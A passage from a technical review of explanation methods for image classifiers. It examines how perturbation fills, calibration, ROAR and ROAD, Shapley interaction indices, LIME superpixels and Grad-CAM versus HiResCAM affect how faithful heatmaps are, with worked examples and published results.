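$$v(S)=D_{KL}\big(P_Y\,\Vert\,f_\emptyset\big)+I\big(f_S;Y\big)-CE\big(f_S\big).$$

The first term measures how far the output for a fully hidden image is from the true frequencies of the classes. The second is the information about the correct class in the network's output for the visible features. The third is the calibration error. If hiding the other regions makes the network overconfident, a region can therefore seem less valuable than it is.

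Their remedy, ReCalX, divides all the class scores by a number called a temperature before the softmax. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. ReCalX uses ten temperatures, one for each range of hidden image area. Decker and colleagues fitted them using 200 labelled photographs, with ten altered copies of each photograph for every range. The table gives the largest calibration error (0 is perfect) at any amount of hiding, measured on at least 5,000 other photographs.

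| Network | Zero fill, original | Zero fill, one temperature fitted to intact photographs | Zero fill, ReCalX | Blur, original | Blur, ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 | 0.416 | 0.014 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 | 0.071 | 0.009 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 | 0.037 | 0.007 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 | 0.055 | 0.010 |

Calibrating on intact photographs, as is usual, increased the error for the transformer ViT. Using blur instead of grey greatly reduced the error in three of the networks but hardly at all in ResNet50, so blur is not always less disruptive.

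The evidence that better calibration produces better heatmaps is weaker. LIME maps changed less under tiny changes to the photograph, with the average change falling from 1.35 to 1.19 for ResNet50 with a zero fill, but a steady map can still be wrong. In an earlier paper, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025), the recalibrated maps also agreed better with the regions that people consider important, which is evidence of plausibility. The test closest to measuring faithfulness used tables of numbers instead of images. On electricity price data, retraining without the three features that ReCalX ranked highest raised the loss by 33%, compared with 24% for the original ranking.

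Decker and colleagues also give a bound on the error in a single image's explanation, but it is too loose to be useful. With 95% probability, the mean squared error is at most twice the calibration error plus $\sqrt{8\ln 20}\approx 4.9$. SHAP values for a class probability lie between −1 and 1, so their squared error cannot exceed 4 even without this bound.

Dividing the scores by a temperature also cannot change the order of the classes. Suppose a partly blackened image of a flatworm gets a score of 6 for "crossword puzzle" and 4 for "flatworm". With a temperature of 2, the scores become 3 and 2. If these are the only classes, the probability of "flatworm" rises from 0.12 to 0.27, but "crossword puzzle" remains the top prediction. ReCalX therefore corrects overconfidence caused by the patch, but not the wrong prediction.

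### Deletion and insertion scores

Deletion and insertion tests have the same fault as heatmaps that depend on a fill, because they too must replace the removed pixels with something. An insertion test starts from an image made entirely of fill, so the images in its first steps are especially unlike any photograph.

The choice of fill can determine which heatmap does best in a deletion test. If the earlier example also has a dark region with a brightness of 0.3 and a weight of −3, the bright region scores 1.6 and the dark one −0.9 against black. Against white, they score −0.4 and 2.1. A heatmap made with black ranks the bright region first and does well in a deletion test with black. In a test with white, removing that region raises the class score, so the same heatmap does badly.

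Jain and colleagues ran a deletion test on ResNet-50 with four rankings of the squares: LIME's ranking for that network, two of LIME's rankings for other networks, and a random ranking. All four changed the network's answers at about the same rate. A learned mask also did no better than random. The maps may still have had some value, because the black squares may have changed the answers before the ranking could make a difference. On the ResNet-50 retrained with black squares, LIME's ranking for that network did better than the others.

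Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the fall in such tests occurs because the altered images are unfamiliar to the network. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and ResNet-50's accuracy dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in this way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for classification was still there. The original network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

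### Retraining after removal: ROAR and ROAD

This result led Hooker and colleagues to a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They compute a heatmap for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, train a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measure its accuracy. If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels held information that the remaining ones could not replace. On three sets of photographs, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. Two other methods did much better. One averages the squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, and the other takes the variance of the gradients over those copies.

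ROAR requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods at five levels of removal with five training runs each, which comes to 450 networks for each collection of images. Because of this, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) uses ROAR only on the small images of CIFAR-10.

A more basic problem is that the retrained network is not the one that needs explaining. For the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag, a faithful heatmap marks the tag, and ROAR removes it. The new network learns to recognise the horses themselves, so its accuracy hardly falls and the faithful heatmap gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all copies of the same information are gone, so they test several levels of removal. This helps when the map ranks the copies highly,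 but a faithful map of the tag need not rank the horse highly.

The retrained network can also learn from the shape of the removed area, as with the sunglasses-shaped mask. ROAD, which Yao Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022, avoids retraining and fills each removed pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours to make the mask harder to detect.

Both tests still favour smooth heatmaps, as Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They blurred heatmaps from various methods without using the photograph or the network. This blurring cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81.

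Another experiment by Song and colleagues shows that compact regions would get better ROAR scores even when chosen without any information about the network. On photographs of 200 bird species, they removed half the pixels, either at random positions or in one random rectangle, then retrained. Accuracy was 71% after removing scattered pixels and 28% after removing the rectangle, so ROAR would rank the rectangle far higher. Compact regions score better because neighbouring pixels can no longer replace the information in the missing ones. This experiment avoids the objection that blurring may deserve its better score because it makes existing information easier to use. For example, if a gradient map scatters its highest values over a bird, blurring it gives a more solid region that covers the bird better.

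This helps to explain why Grad-CAM's smooth maps slightly outperformed the more detailed maps from the method in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*. The difference largely disappeared when the researchers smoothed their own maps. A ranking by ROAR or ROAD is therefore more informative when the maps are similarly smooth.

### Painting in the runner-up class

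*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) replaces the meaningless fill with generated image content. Stable Diffusion repaints the 10% to 50% of the photograph that a heatmap ranks highest, so that it shows the class to which the network gave its second-highest score. The heatmap earns points only if the network's answer changes to that class, and not to another such as "jigsaw puzzle". The number of points also depends on whether a new heatmap for the second class highlights the repainted area or places that already supported that class.

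A good test should at least distinguish real heatmaps from random ones. Cohen and colleagues measured the average distance between the two on a scale from 0 to 1. For ResNet-50, it was 0.49 with their test, 0.43 with blur, 0.26 with deleted pixels and 0.22 with the average colour. Their test had a larger advantage over blur on VGG (0.55 against 0.42). On a vision transformer, it did about as well as blur and the average colour.

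The new test also changes the ranking of the methods. For convolutional networks, the older tests ranked SmoothGrad first, whereas the new one ranks Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient method, first. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad's scattered pixels had been changing the networks' answers by making the images strange. They also showed pairs of heatmaps that the tests ranked differently to 22 people, who overwhelmingly chose the map that scored higher on the new test. They count this in the test's favour, but people's preferences are evidence that a map is plausible, and a test of faithfulness should sometimes give a different ranking.

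Another possible reason for the new ranking is that the test favours compact maps, for much the same reason as ROAR. Stable Diffusion cannot repaint isolated pixels well, so the test first merges each heatmap into squares of 16 × 16 pixels. Painting a convincing cat into one large region is also easier than painting it into many small ones. Cohen and colleagues stop at 50% because beyond that the model often adds a second object. This could also happen with smaller regions, and the network's answer would then change even if it had never relied on the repainted area. The test also works only for classes that Stable Diffusion can draw recognisably, which for ResNet-50 and VGG meant 661 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

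## Evidence spread over several parts of an image

Occlusion gives each region one number, measured with the rest of the photograph intact, so even a perfect fill for the covered region would not resolve Wan and Choe's complaint about local features. Such numbers describe a network fully only if the effects of the regions are additive. If a network can recognise a dog from either its head or its tail, covering the head may change nothing, although the head is good evidence.

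### Two regions and two networks

Suppose two networks each compute a score from two regions of an image, a and b, each of which counts as 1 when visible and 0 when covered. The first network's score is the larger of the two numbers, so either region is enough for a score of 1. The second network's score is their product, so both regions must be visible. Both networks give the intact image a score of 1.

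| | Either is enough (larger number) | Both are necessary (product) |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the score with only a covered | 0 | 1 |
| Fall with only b covered | 0 | 1 |
| Fall with both covered | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values of a and b | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Pair term | −1 | 1 |

When either of two regions is enough to produce the full score, covering one at a time leaves the score unchanged, so occlusion assigns zero to both, although together they account for the whole score. When both regions are necessary, covering either one removes the whole score, so the two drops add up to twice the score.

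SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that makes the regions' values add up to the score. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that region is revealed, taken over all possible orders and starting with everything hidden. In a network for which either of two regions is enough, the region revealed first gets 1 and the other gets 0. In a network that needs both, the region revealed last gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each region comes first in half of the orders and last in the other half, so each gets 1/2 in both networks. The Shapley values therefore don't show whether the network would keep its score or lose it if one region were hidden.

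Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, tell such cases apart by giving the pair a number of its own:

$$F(ab)-F(a)-F(b)+F(\varnothing),$$

where $F$ is the score with only the listed regions visible. If either region is enough, the pair term is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which marks the regions as substitutes. If both are necessary, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Each region also gets the score it produces alone, so the explanation consists of 1, 1 and −1 for one network and 0, 0 and 1 for the other.

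### Interactions among more than two regions

With more than two regions, the pair term depends on what else is visible, and there are several ways to average it. Suppose a network needs any two of three regions, a, b and c. The term for a and b is 1 if c is hidden, because the network then needs both, and −1 if c is visible, because either one is then enough. An older measure, the Shapley interaction index, weights the two cases equally and gives 0, the same value as for two regions that don't interact. The Shapley-Taylor index gives more weight to the case with less visible, so each of the three pairs gets 1/3.

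Dhamdhere and colleagues regard the zero as a defect, and it is clearly misleading as a description of this network. But no index is correct for every purpose. *Faith-Shap* (2022) describes three indices, each the only one that satisfies its own list of axioms, so the choice between them depends on which axioms one finds reasonable.

Two regions can also be redundant because they carry the same information, as two patches of the same fur do, regardless of how the network uses them. *InstaSHAP* (2025) warns that when inputs are correlated, Shapley values mix this redundancy in the data with effects that arise only when inputs combine.

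Some recent methods show or use interactions directly. For networks that take both text and images, *MultiSHAP* (2025) draws a separate heatmap for each word, with red patches that strengthen the word's effect on the prediction and blue ones that suppress it. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) addresses the simpler problem of choosing a short list of key regions. In a photograph of a bear divided into 247 regions, those with the highest Shapley values included seven small spots on the animal's shoulders that interacted strongly. A method that penalises such interactions chose a more varied set with a slightly lower total Shapley value.

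### What random masks can test

A grid of 49 regions has about 560 trillion subsets, but only 1,176 of them are pairs. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, measured ResNet-50 at 570 photographs a second. At that speed, covering every pair would take about two seconds, and covering every subset would take about 31,000 years. Testing the pairs would reveal when either of two regions is enough for the network, but it would miss evidence that appears three times, because one copy would always remain uncovered.

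Random masks also hide larger groups. With 50 superpixels, the default according to *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), LIME's 1,000 altered images cover about one in a trillion of the possible combinations. If each superpixel is hidden half the time, any particular pair is still hidden together in about 250 of the images, but a particular group of five is hidden in only about 31, and a group of ten in about one. RISE uses more masks, 8,000 for ResNet-50, but Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021) point out in *Believe The HiPe* that nobody can know in advance how many are enough.

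Averaging the results from different masks discards some of the information in them. Suppose LIME's linear model is fitted with equal weights to the four images made by showing or hiding regions a and b. Each region gets a coefficient of 1/2, whether either region alone is enough for the classification or both are necessary. Only the model's constant differs (1/4 if either is enough, −1/4 if both are necessary), and the heatmap does not show it.

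An average can even have the wrong sign for a particular photograph. In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish dogs, cats and birds. They put a red marker on every dog picture, 30% of the cat pictures and no bird pictures. Adding the marker raised the score for "cat" when little of the cat was visible, presumably because it ruled out a bird, but lowered the score when much of the cat was visible, because the marker was evidence for a dog.

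The same reversal occurred in ordinary photographs. In a partly masked photograph of a stove, the score for "stove" was 9.00 without the fire and 7.80 with it. The Shapley values of the patches containing the fire still added up to 3.60, because the fire helps when little else is visible. This is a correct average but a poor guide to whether the fire helped in the full photograph. Plain occlusion could answer that better because it leaves everything else in place.

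Nagarajan and colleagues recommend another rule from game theory, the least core. It divides the score among the patches to minimize the largest shortfall between what any group of patches gets and what that group would score alone. If the stove scores higher without the fire, the other patches must get most of that higher score, which leaves little for the fire. The fire's share fell to 0.85.

The least core still does not distinguish two regions that are each enough from two that are both necessary. If either region is enough, the smallest possible shortfall is 1/2 and each region gets 1/2. If both are necessary, any division of the score satisfies the rule without a shortfall, and the version used for the stove, which prefers equal shares, again gives 1/2 each. It is unclear how often Shapley values mislead in this way, because the researchers analysed only regions whose effect changed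 from positive to negative, 354 of them for ResNet-50.

### Images whose class depends on a combination

With real photographs, nobody knows whether the evidence is joint. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) therefore uses artificial images designed to make it joint. Each is a 64 × 64 greyscale image with a T-shaped and an L-shaped figure in fixed places, both blended into a noisy background. Either figure may be lighter or darker than the background. The image belongs to one class if both are lighter or both are darker, and to the other if they differ. All four combinations are equally common, so one figure alone gives no information about the class.

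A small convolutional network classified every test image correctly. Clark and colleagues measured how much of each heatmap's importance fell on the two figures, and how far the rest would have to move to reach them. They tested 16 explanation methods, but left out three for the convolutional network on these images because of training problems. When the background was smooth noise, a simple edge filter, which uses no network, did better than nearly all the methods.

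The heatmaps did poorly, but this doesn't prove that they were unfaithful. In smooth noise, neighbouring pixels have similar values, so a network can use the background next to a figure to estimate the background underneath it. If a pixel in the figure has the value 7 and the background beside it is 5, subtracting gives the figure's contribution, 2. The background pixel carries no information about the class by itself, and statisticians call it a suppressor variable. Clark and colleagues define importance by a pixel's relation to the class, so they count any importance given to this pixel as an error. But if the network used the pixel, a heatmap meant to show what the network used should mark it.

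A heatmap with a perfect score on this test would also not show whether the class depends on the combination of the two figures or each figure adds evidence separately, because it would mark both figures in either case. A pair term would show the difference. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends this kind of test to brain scans with artificial lesions, where the shapes and backgrounds are less regular, but it still compares each map with a set of correct pixels.

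### How wrong one number per region must be

A mathematical bound can show how much any list of single numbers must leave out, however it was calculated. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, give each feature $i$ a number $\alpha_i$ and compare the sum for every subset $S$ with the actual effect of removing that subset:

$$\sum_{S}\Big|\,f(x)-f(x_{\neg S})-\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_i\,\Big|,$$

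where $x_{\neg S}$ is the input without the features in $S$.

In the network that needs both a and b, removing either region or both lowers the score by 1. Assigning 1 to each region gives the correct fall for each alone, but the sum of 2 overstates the fall for the pair by 1. Assigning 1/2 to each gives the correct fall for the pair but understates the fall for each region alone by 1/2. The total error is 1 in both cases, and no other assignment gives a smaller total.

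You and colleagues calculated the smallest possible total for products of 2 to 20 features and found that it grows exponentially, reaching about 185,000 at 20 features according to their fitted curve. They also found exponential growth when the score is the sum of two products that share some features and the test reveals features instead of removing them. They conclude that models with one number per feature fundamentally cannot handle high-dimensional data.

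The growth in error is less serious than it seems because the number of subsets also grows exponentially. Twenty features have over a million subsets, so an error of 185,000 is about 0.18 per subset, compared with 0.25 for two features. In the case with two products, the fitted total at 20 features is about 200, mainly because most subsets complete neither product. Continued exponential growth is also a conjecture based on these calculations. But the bound proves that no list of single numbers can be right for every subset, and the error may be large for the few subsets that someone cares about.

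Assigning values to groups of features can remove the error completely. The product network needs only one group, which contains a and b and has the value 1. The network for which either region is enough needs three groups: a with 1, b with 1, and the pair with −1, as in the Shapley-Taylor index. In general, You and colleagues prove that a score made up of $m$ products needs at most $m$ groups.

For real images, nobody knows the right groups in advance, so the method learns them. It selects up to 20 groups, each with a fifth of the image's patches, and passes each group separately through an existing classifier. The weighted results add up exactly to the prediction. But the groups explain the predictions of this new system, not those of the original classifier. In the paper's ImageNet test, the new system misclassified 26.7% of the photographs, compared with 9.7% for the original vision transformer.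 The groups also do not show how the patches within them work together.

### BagNets

Brendel and Bethge built a network that combines evidence from separate places only by adding it. Their BagNets replace most of the 3 × 3 filters in ResNet-50 with 1 × 1 filters, so each unit in the last convolutional layer depends on a square patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network computes a score for every class from each patch, then averages the scores over the image. A heatmap of the patch scores therefore shows exactly how the network arrived at the class score.

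This reduces accuracy somewhat. With 33-pixel patches, the correct class was among the network's top five answers for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17-pixel patches, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. VGG-16 reaches about 90%. On a stricter count of errors, You and colleagues report an error rate of 50.1% for a BagNet and 9.7% for the vision transformer in the same test. BagNets are also slower, processing about 155 photographs a second compared with 570 for ResNet-50, because they shrink their feature maps less.

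The heatmaps show that a BagNet often recognises a tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold up the fish for the photograph. The heatmap is certainly right about this, whereas someone might dismiss a similar heatmap for an ordinary network as an error of the method. Brendel and Bethge also note that five loose wheels would count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than a normal photograph of a bicycle, because the network cannot check whether the wheels are attached to a frame.

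The map is exact only down to the size of a patch. A patch of 33 × 33 pixels has 3,267 colour values, and a deep network still combines them in ways the map does not explain. If regions a and b both lie inside one patch, the map does not show whether the network needs both or whether either is enough.

In a BagNet, if squares of an image are far enough apart, the changes in the class score from replacing each one separately add up to the change from replacing them all together. Brendel and Bethge tested whether ordinary networks behave the same way. They divided photographs into squares and replaced a quarter of them with their average colour, first one at a time and then all together. For VGG-16, the sum of the separate changes correlated strongly with the joint change once the squares were wider than about 30 pixels, while deeper networks showed stronger interactions. Brendel and Bethge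 conclude that distant parts of an image interact little in VGG-16. Correlation is a lenient test of this, because it would be perfect even if the joint change were always half the sum of the separate changes, as it might be when evidence is redundant.

### Colour, texture and overall shape

Some properties of a photograph are not located in any one part of it. Suppose a network calls a photograph a sunset if at least 25 of its 49 regions are reddish, and that in one photograph all 49 are. Covering any one region, or even any 24, would not change the classification. Shapley values would give each region 1/49 of the score, which is fair but produces a uniform map. A reader could not tell from the map that the network responds to redness, let alone that only about half the regions need to be reddish.

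LIME's usual fill makes this worse. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, calculated what LIME returns for a network whose score is a weighted sum of pixel values. The coefficient of a superpixel $J$ is

$$\beta_J=\sum_{u\in J}\lambda_u\,(x_u-\bar x_J),$$

where $\lambda_u$ is the weight of pixel $u$, $x_u$ its value and $\bar x_J$ the average value that replaces it. If the score is the average redness of the photograph, all the weights are equal and the differences cancel, so every superpixel gets exactly zero. LIME would find no evidence anywhere for a score that depends on every pixel.

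Texture also repeats across an image, so covering one patch of a leopard's coat leaves plenty of spots elsewhere. Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with a method that keeps local textures but destroys the overall arrangement. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many of the scrambled pictures hard to recognise. A heatmap of an intact leopard photograph would probably cover the animal whether the network relied on its outline or its fur. Changing texture everywhere at once is a much better way to find out which one the network used than making a heatmap.

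Recognizing an overall shape is closer to what the product network does, since a square with one side missing may no longer count as a square. Occlusion would then give each of the four sides the full score, and the heatmap would look as if any one side were sufficient evidence.

### Patches and superpixels of different sizes

The size of the regions determines whether evidence is spread over several of them in the first place. Garreau and Mardaoui worked this out for LIME with a very simple network that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. With equal weights for all the altered images, LIME's coefficient for a superpixel is twice the difference between the average output with that superpixel visible and the average output overall. If the shape extends over $p$ superpixels and the fill is black, it is complete only when all $p$ are visible, so each gets

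$$2\left(\frac{1}{2^{p-1}}-\frac{1}{2^{p}}\right)=\frac{1}{2^{p-1}}.$$

The formula gives the same answer for a network that needs any one of the $p$ superpixels. Its average output is 1 when a given superpixel is visible and $1-1/2^{p}$ overall, and twice the difference is again $1/2^{p-1}$. So LIME cannot distinguish the two networks for any $p$, and the importance it assigns to each superpixel approaches zero as $p$ grows.

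| Superpixels that share the evidence | LIME coefficient of each | Shapley value of each | Images out of 1,000 with all of them visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 500 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 250 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 1/5 | 31 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 1/10 | 1 |

When the shape covers ten superpixels, their coefficients add up to only 0.02, although the network's output depends on nothing else. Only about one in 1,000 images would contain the complete shape, so much of the result would be due to chance. Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments on handwritten digits, using LIME's default settings, agreed with their formula. They consider the even division sensible, since all these superpixels are relevant, but they note that the coefficient is halved even if only a sliver of the shape falls into a second superpixel. A small shift in a superpixel boundary can therefore change the map considerably without any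 change in the network.

Such shifts are common in practice. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that noise in an image can change superpixel sizes so much that LIME marks different areas as relevant. It lets the user draw the regions by hand, but this builds a person's idea of the relevant parts into the explanation. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) compared several ways of dividing images of malaria cells and found that LIME's default marked more irrelevant areas than the alternatives. The method that worked best produces small, even superpixels, and the study warns that it might do worse with large, irregular features.

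Cooper and colleagues try to avoid choosing a size. Their method covers large overlapping squares one at a time, starting with squares 56 pixels wide for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. It then divides the squares that lowered the output most into smaller ones and repeats the process. It is over 20 times faster than comparable methods because it skips squares that seem unimportant at the start. But if two distant squares contain the same evidence and either is enough, covering one changes nothing, and the method may discard both before dividing them.

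Smaller regions give a more detailed map but divide the evidence among more regions. Larger regions keep joint evidence together but do not show where in the region it lies. Running a method at several region sizes can at least show whether the result depends on the size.

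## Grad-CAM on a network that cannot see the bottom of the image

LIME and RISE have to divide a photograph into regions or masks before testing it. Activation maps use the cells of the network's last feature maps as regions and need no altered images. But Grad-CAM, the most widely used activation-map method, gives each feature map a single weight for the whole image, even though a network may use the same feature differently in different places or ignore it in some. Grad-CAM can therefore highlight part of a photograph that had no effect on the class score.

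### How CAM and Grad-CAM weight the feature maps

CAM applies to networks that average each of their last feature maps and compute the class scores directly from these averages. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, noticed that one can then change the order of the two sums in the class score. With $Z$ cells in each map, $A^k_{ij}$ the value of map $k$ at cell $(i,j)$, and $w^c_k$ the weight of map $k$ for class $c$, the score is

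$$y^c=\sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The expression in brackets is the CAM heatmap. The class score is exactly the average of the heatmap's cells plus a constant bias, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero.

Networks with several fully connected layers, such as AlexNet and VGG-16, don't have this form. To use CAM on them, Zhou and colleagues removed those layers, added average pooling and trained the networks further. VGG's error on ImageNet rose from 31.2% to 33.4%, and AlexNet's from 42.6% to 51.1%. In addition, the heatmaps explained the modified networks, not the original ones.

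Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for retraining by replacing the weights $w^c_k$ with average gradients:

$$\alpha^c_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha^c_k A^k\Big).$$

Grad-CAM averages the gradients $\partial y^c/\partial A^k_{ij}$ over each feature map, multiplies every cell of the map by that average, adds up the maps and sets negative totals to zero with a ReLU. Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU to keep only evidence in favour of the class.

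As evidence of faithfulness, the Grad-CAM paper compares the heatmaps with occlusion maps for 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, and the paper concludes that Grad-CAM is more faithful than all existing methods. But 0.254 is a low correlation, and occlusion maps depend on the value used to fill the occluded region, so this is weak support even for the ranking of the methods.

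### What the average leaves out

Suppose a network has one feature map with 2 × 2 cells, all with the value 1, and its class score is the sum of the two cells in the top row. The gradient is 1 in the top row and 0 in the bottom row. Grad-CAM multiplies every cell by the average gradient, 0.5, so it marks all four equally, although the bottom row has no effect on the score.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed multiplying each cell by its own gradient instead:

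$$L^c_{\text{HiResCAM}}=\sum_k\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k,$$

where $\odot$ means cell-by-cell multiplication. In the example, this gives 1 for each cell in the top row and 0 for each cell in the bottom row.

The table compares the two methods on this network and three variants. Both methods give the same result in every row. All results are from before the final ReLU.

| Weights, top / bottom row | Feature map, top / bottom row | Class score | Grad-CAM, top / bottom row | HiResCAM, top / bottom row |
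|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 2 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 / 0 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 / 1 | 2 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| 1 / −1 | 1 / 1 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / −1 |
| 1 / −1 | 1 / 0 | 2 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |

Grad-CAM returns the same heatmap for a network that uses only the top row and for one that uses all four cells equally. If the weights are 1 in the top row and −1 in the bottom row, they average to zero, so the heatmap is always blank, even when the feature appears only in the top row and raises the score to 2.

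A real network has hundreds of feature maps, and their errors may cancel or add up. The example therefore shows that Grad-CAM can mark unused cells, but not how often or how strongly it does so in practice.

### Cutting off the lower rows of VGG-16

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, measured the effect in a trained network that could not use the bottom of its input. They started from VGG-16 and removed the last pooling step, which left 256 feature maps of 14 × 14 cells as input to the first fully connected layer. They fixed all of that layer's weights for the lowest nine rows of cells at zero throughout training.

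This cuts off a smaller fraction of the photograph than of the feature maps. Each cell can depend on a square 196 pixels wide, so the fifth row of cells, the lowest that the network still uses, can depend on pixels down to about row 170 of 224. Only the last 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, cannot influence the class scores.

The network still classified photographs reasonably well. Its top answer was correct for 66.5% of ImageNet test photographs, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the cut. The correct class was among its top five answers for 87.0%, compared with 90.4%. Taimeskhanov and colleagues say the loss was small because the object is usually in the centre of ImageNet photographs.

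They then made two sets of 100 images, each with one image for each of 100 animal classes:

- STACK-MIX combines two photographs of the same kind of animal. The upper 170 rows of pixels come from one and the lower 54 from the other.
- STACK-GEN contains pictures that the image generator DALL·E 3 produced from requests for one animal stacked on top of another of the same kind. The researchers cropped them so that one animal was mostly in the unseen part.

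A heatmap for the network's answer should be blank in the part of the image the network cannot see. The measure of how far it is from blank is the norm of the heatmap's lower 54 rows (the square root of the sum of their squared values) as a percentage of the norm of the whole heatmap. The table gives the average percentages.

| Method | How it weights a feature map | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
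| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Average of positive gradients, adjusted with higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGradCAM | Average gradient, with more weight on active cells | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| ScoreCAM | Class score for the photograph masked with the feature map | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| AblationCAM | Relative fall in the class score without the feature map | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | Search for weights whose heatmap, used as a mask, gives a high class score | 32.7 | 32.0 |
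| EigenCAM | Main pattern in the feature maps, whatever the class | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | Separate gradient for every cell | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These numbers are not percentages of the heatmap. A uniform heatmap would score $100\sqrt{54/224}\approx 49$, although only 24% of it lies in the unseen part. Grad-CAM's average of 22.7 is less than half the uniform map's score, and its results varied widely between images (standard deviation 13.4). The average and standard deviation imply that about 7% of the sum of squares lay in the unseen part on average, compared with 24% for a uniform map, but any emphasis there is an error. EigenCAM did slightly worse than a uniform map.

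The images make the error more likely because the animal in the unseen part activates the same feature maps as the one above it. The scores might be lower for images with grass or pavement at the bottom, as in many ordinary photographs. On the other hand, the measure covers only the unseen pixels, so it leaves out whatever Grad-CAM shows in the sixth to tenth rows of cells. The network ignores these rows too, although they lie over pixels it can use through higher cells.

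ScoreCAM and AblationCAM use no gradients, yet they did hardly better than Grad-CAM. The problem is that all three methods give a whole feature map a single weight, however they calculate it. Eshghi and colleagues conclude in their review that methods without gradients often improve faithfulness or localisation but require more computation. That improvement evidently need not extend to a feature map that the network uses in only some places.

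### A theorem about untrained networks

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also study a simpler network with one convolutional layer, a max-pooling step and one linear layer that ignores the lower half of the maps. The other weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean zero. They prove that if the network has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value at any position is above a bound that grows with the brightness of the image patch underneath. So Grad-CAM is positive on average wherever the image is not completely black, including in the lower half, which cannot affect the score.

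"On average" here means over many random networks, and the average is positive because of the final ReLU. The average weight of each feature map is as likely to be negative as positive, so in any single random network, the weighted sum at a given position in the ignored half has about an even chance of being negative. When it is negative, ReLU sets it to zero and Grad-CAM leaves that position blank.

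The theorem covers only untrained networks. The researchers cite work showing that some networks stay close to their random starting weights during training, but a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs may not be one of them. The experiment with the masked VGG-16 is better evidence for trained networks. The researchers also defend the restriction to one linear layer by noting that this has been the dominant design since ResNet. But ResNets average each feature map before that layer, and the averaging makes a decisive difference.

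### Networks in which averaging loses nothing

If a network replaces each feature map with its mean before doing anything else, a small change to one cell has the same effect as an equal change to any other cell of that map. The gradient is then the same everywhere. For a network that goes straight from the means to the class scores, it is

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=\frac{w^c_k}{Z},$$

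and averaging identical numbers changes nothing. Draelos and Carin prove that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same heatmap in this case, up to a constant factor that disappears when software scales the map for display. The result holds for standard ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets, provided that the methods use the feature maps that enter the pooling step.

This limits the failure considerably, since most convolutional classifiers after VGG use global average pooling. But Selvaraju and colleagues developed Grad-CAM to extend CAM to networks without this design, where averaging can mislead.

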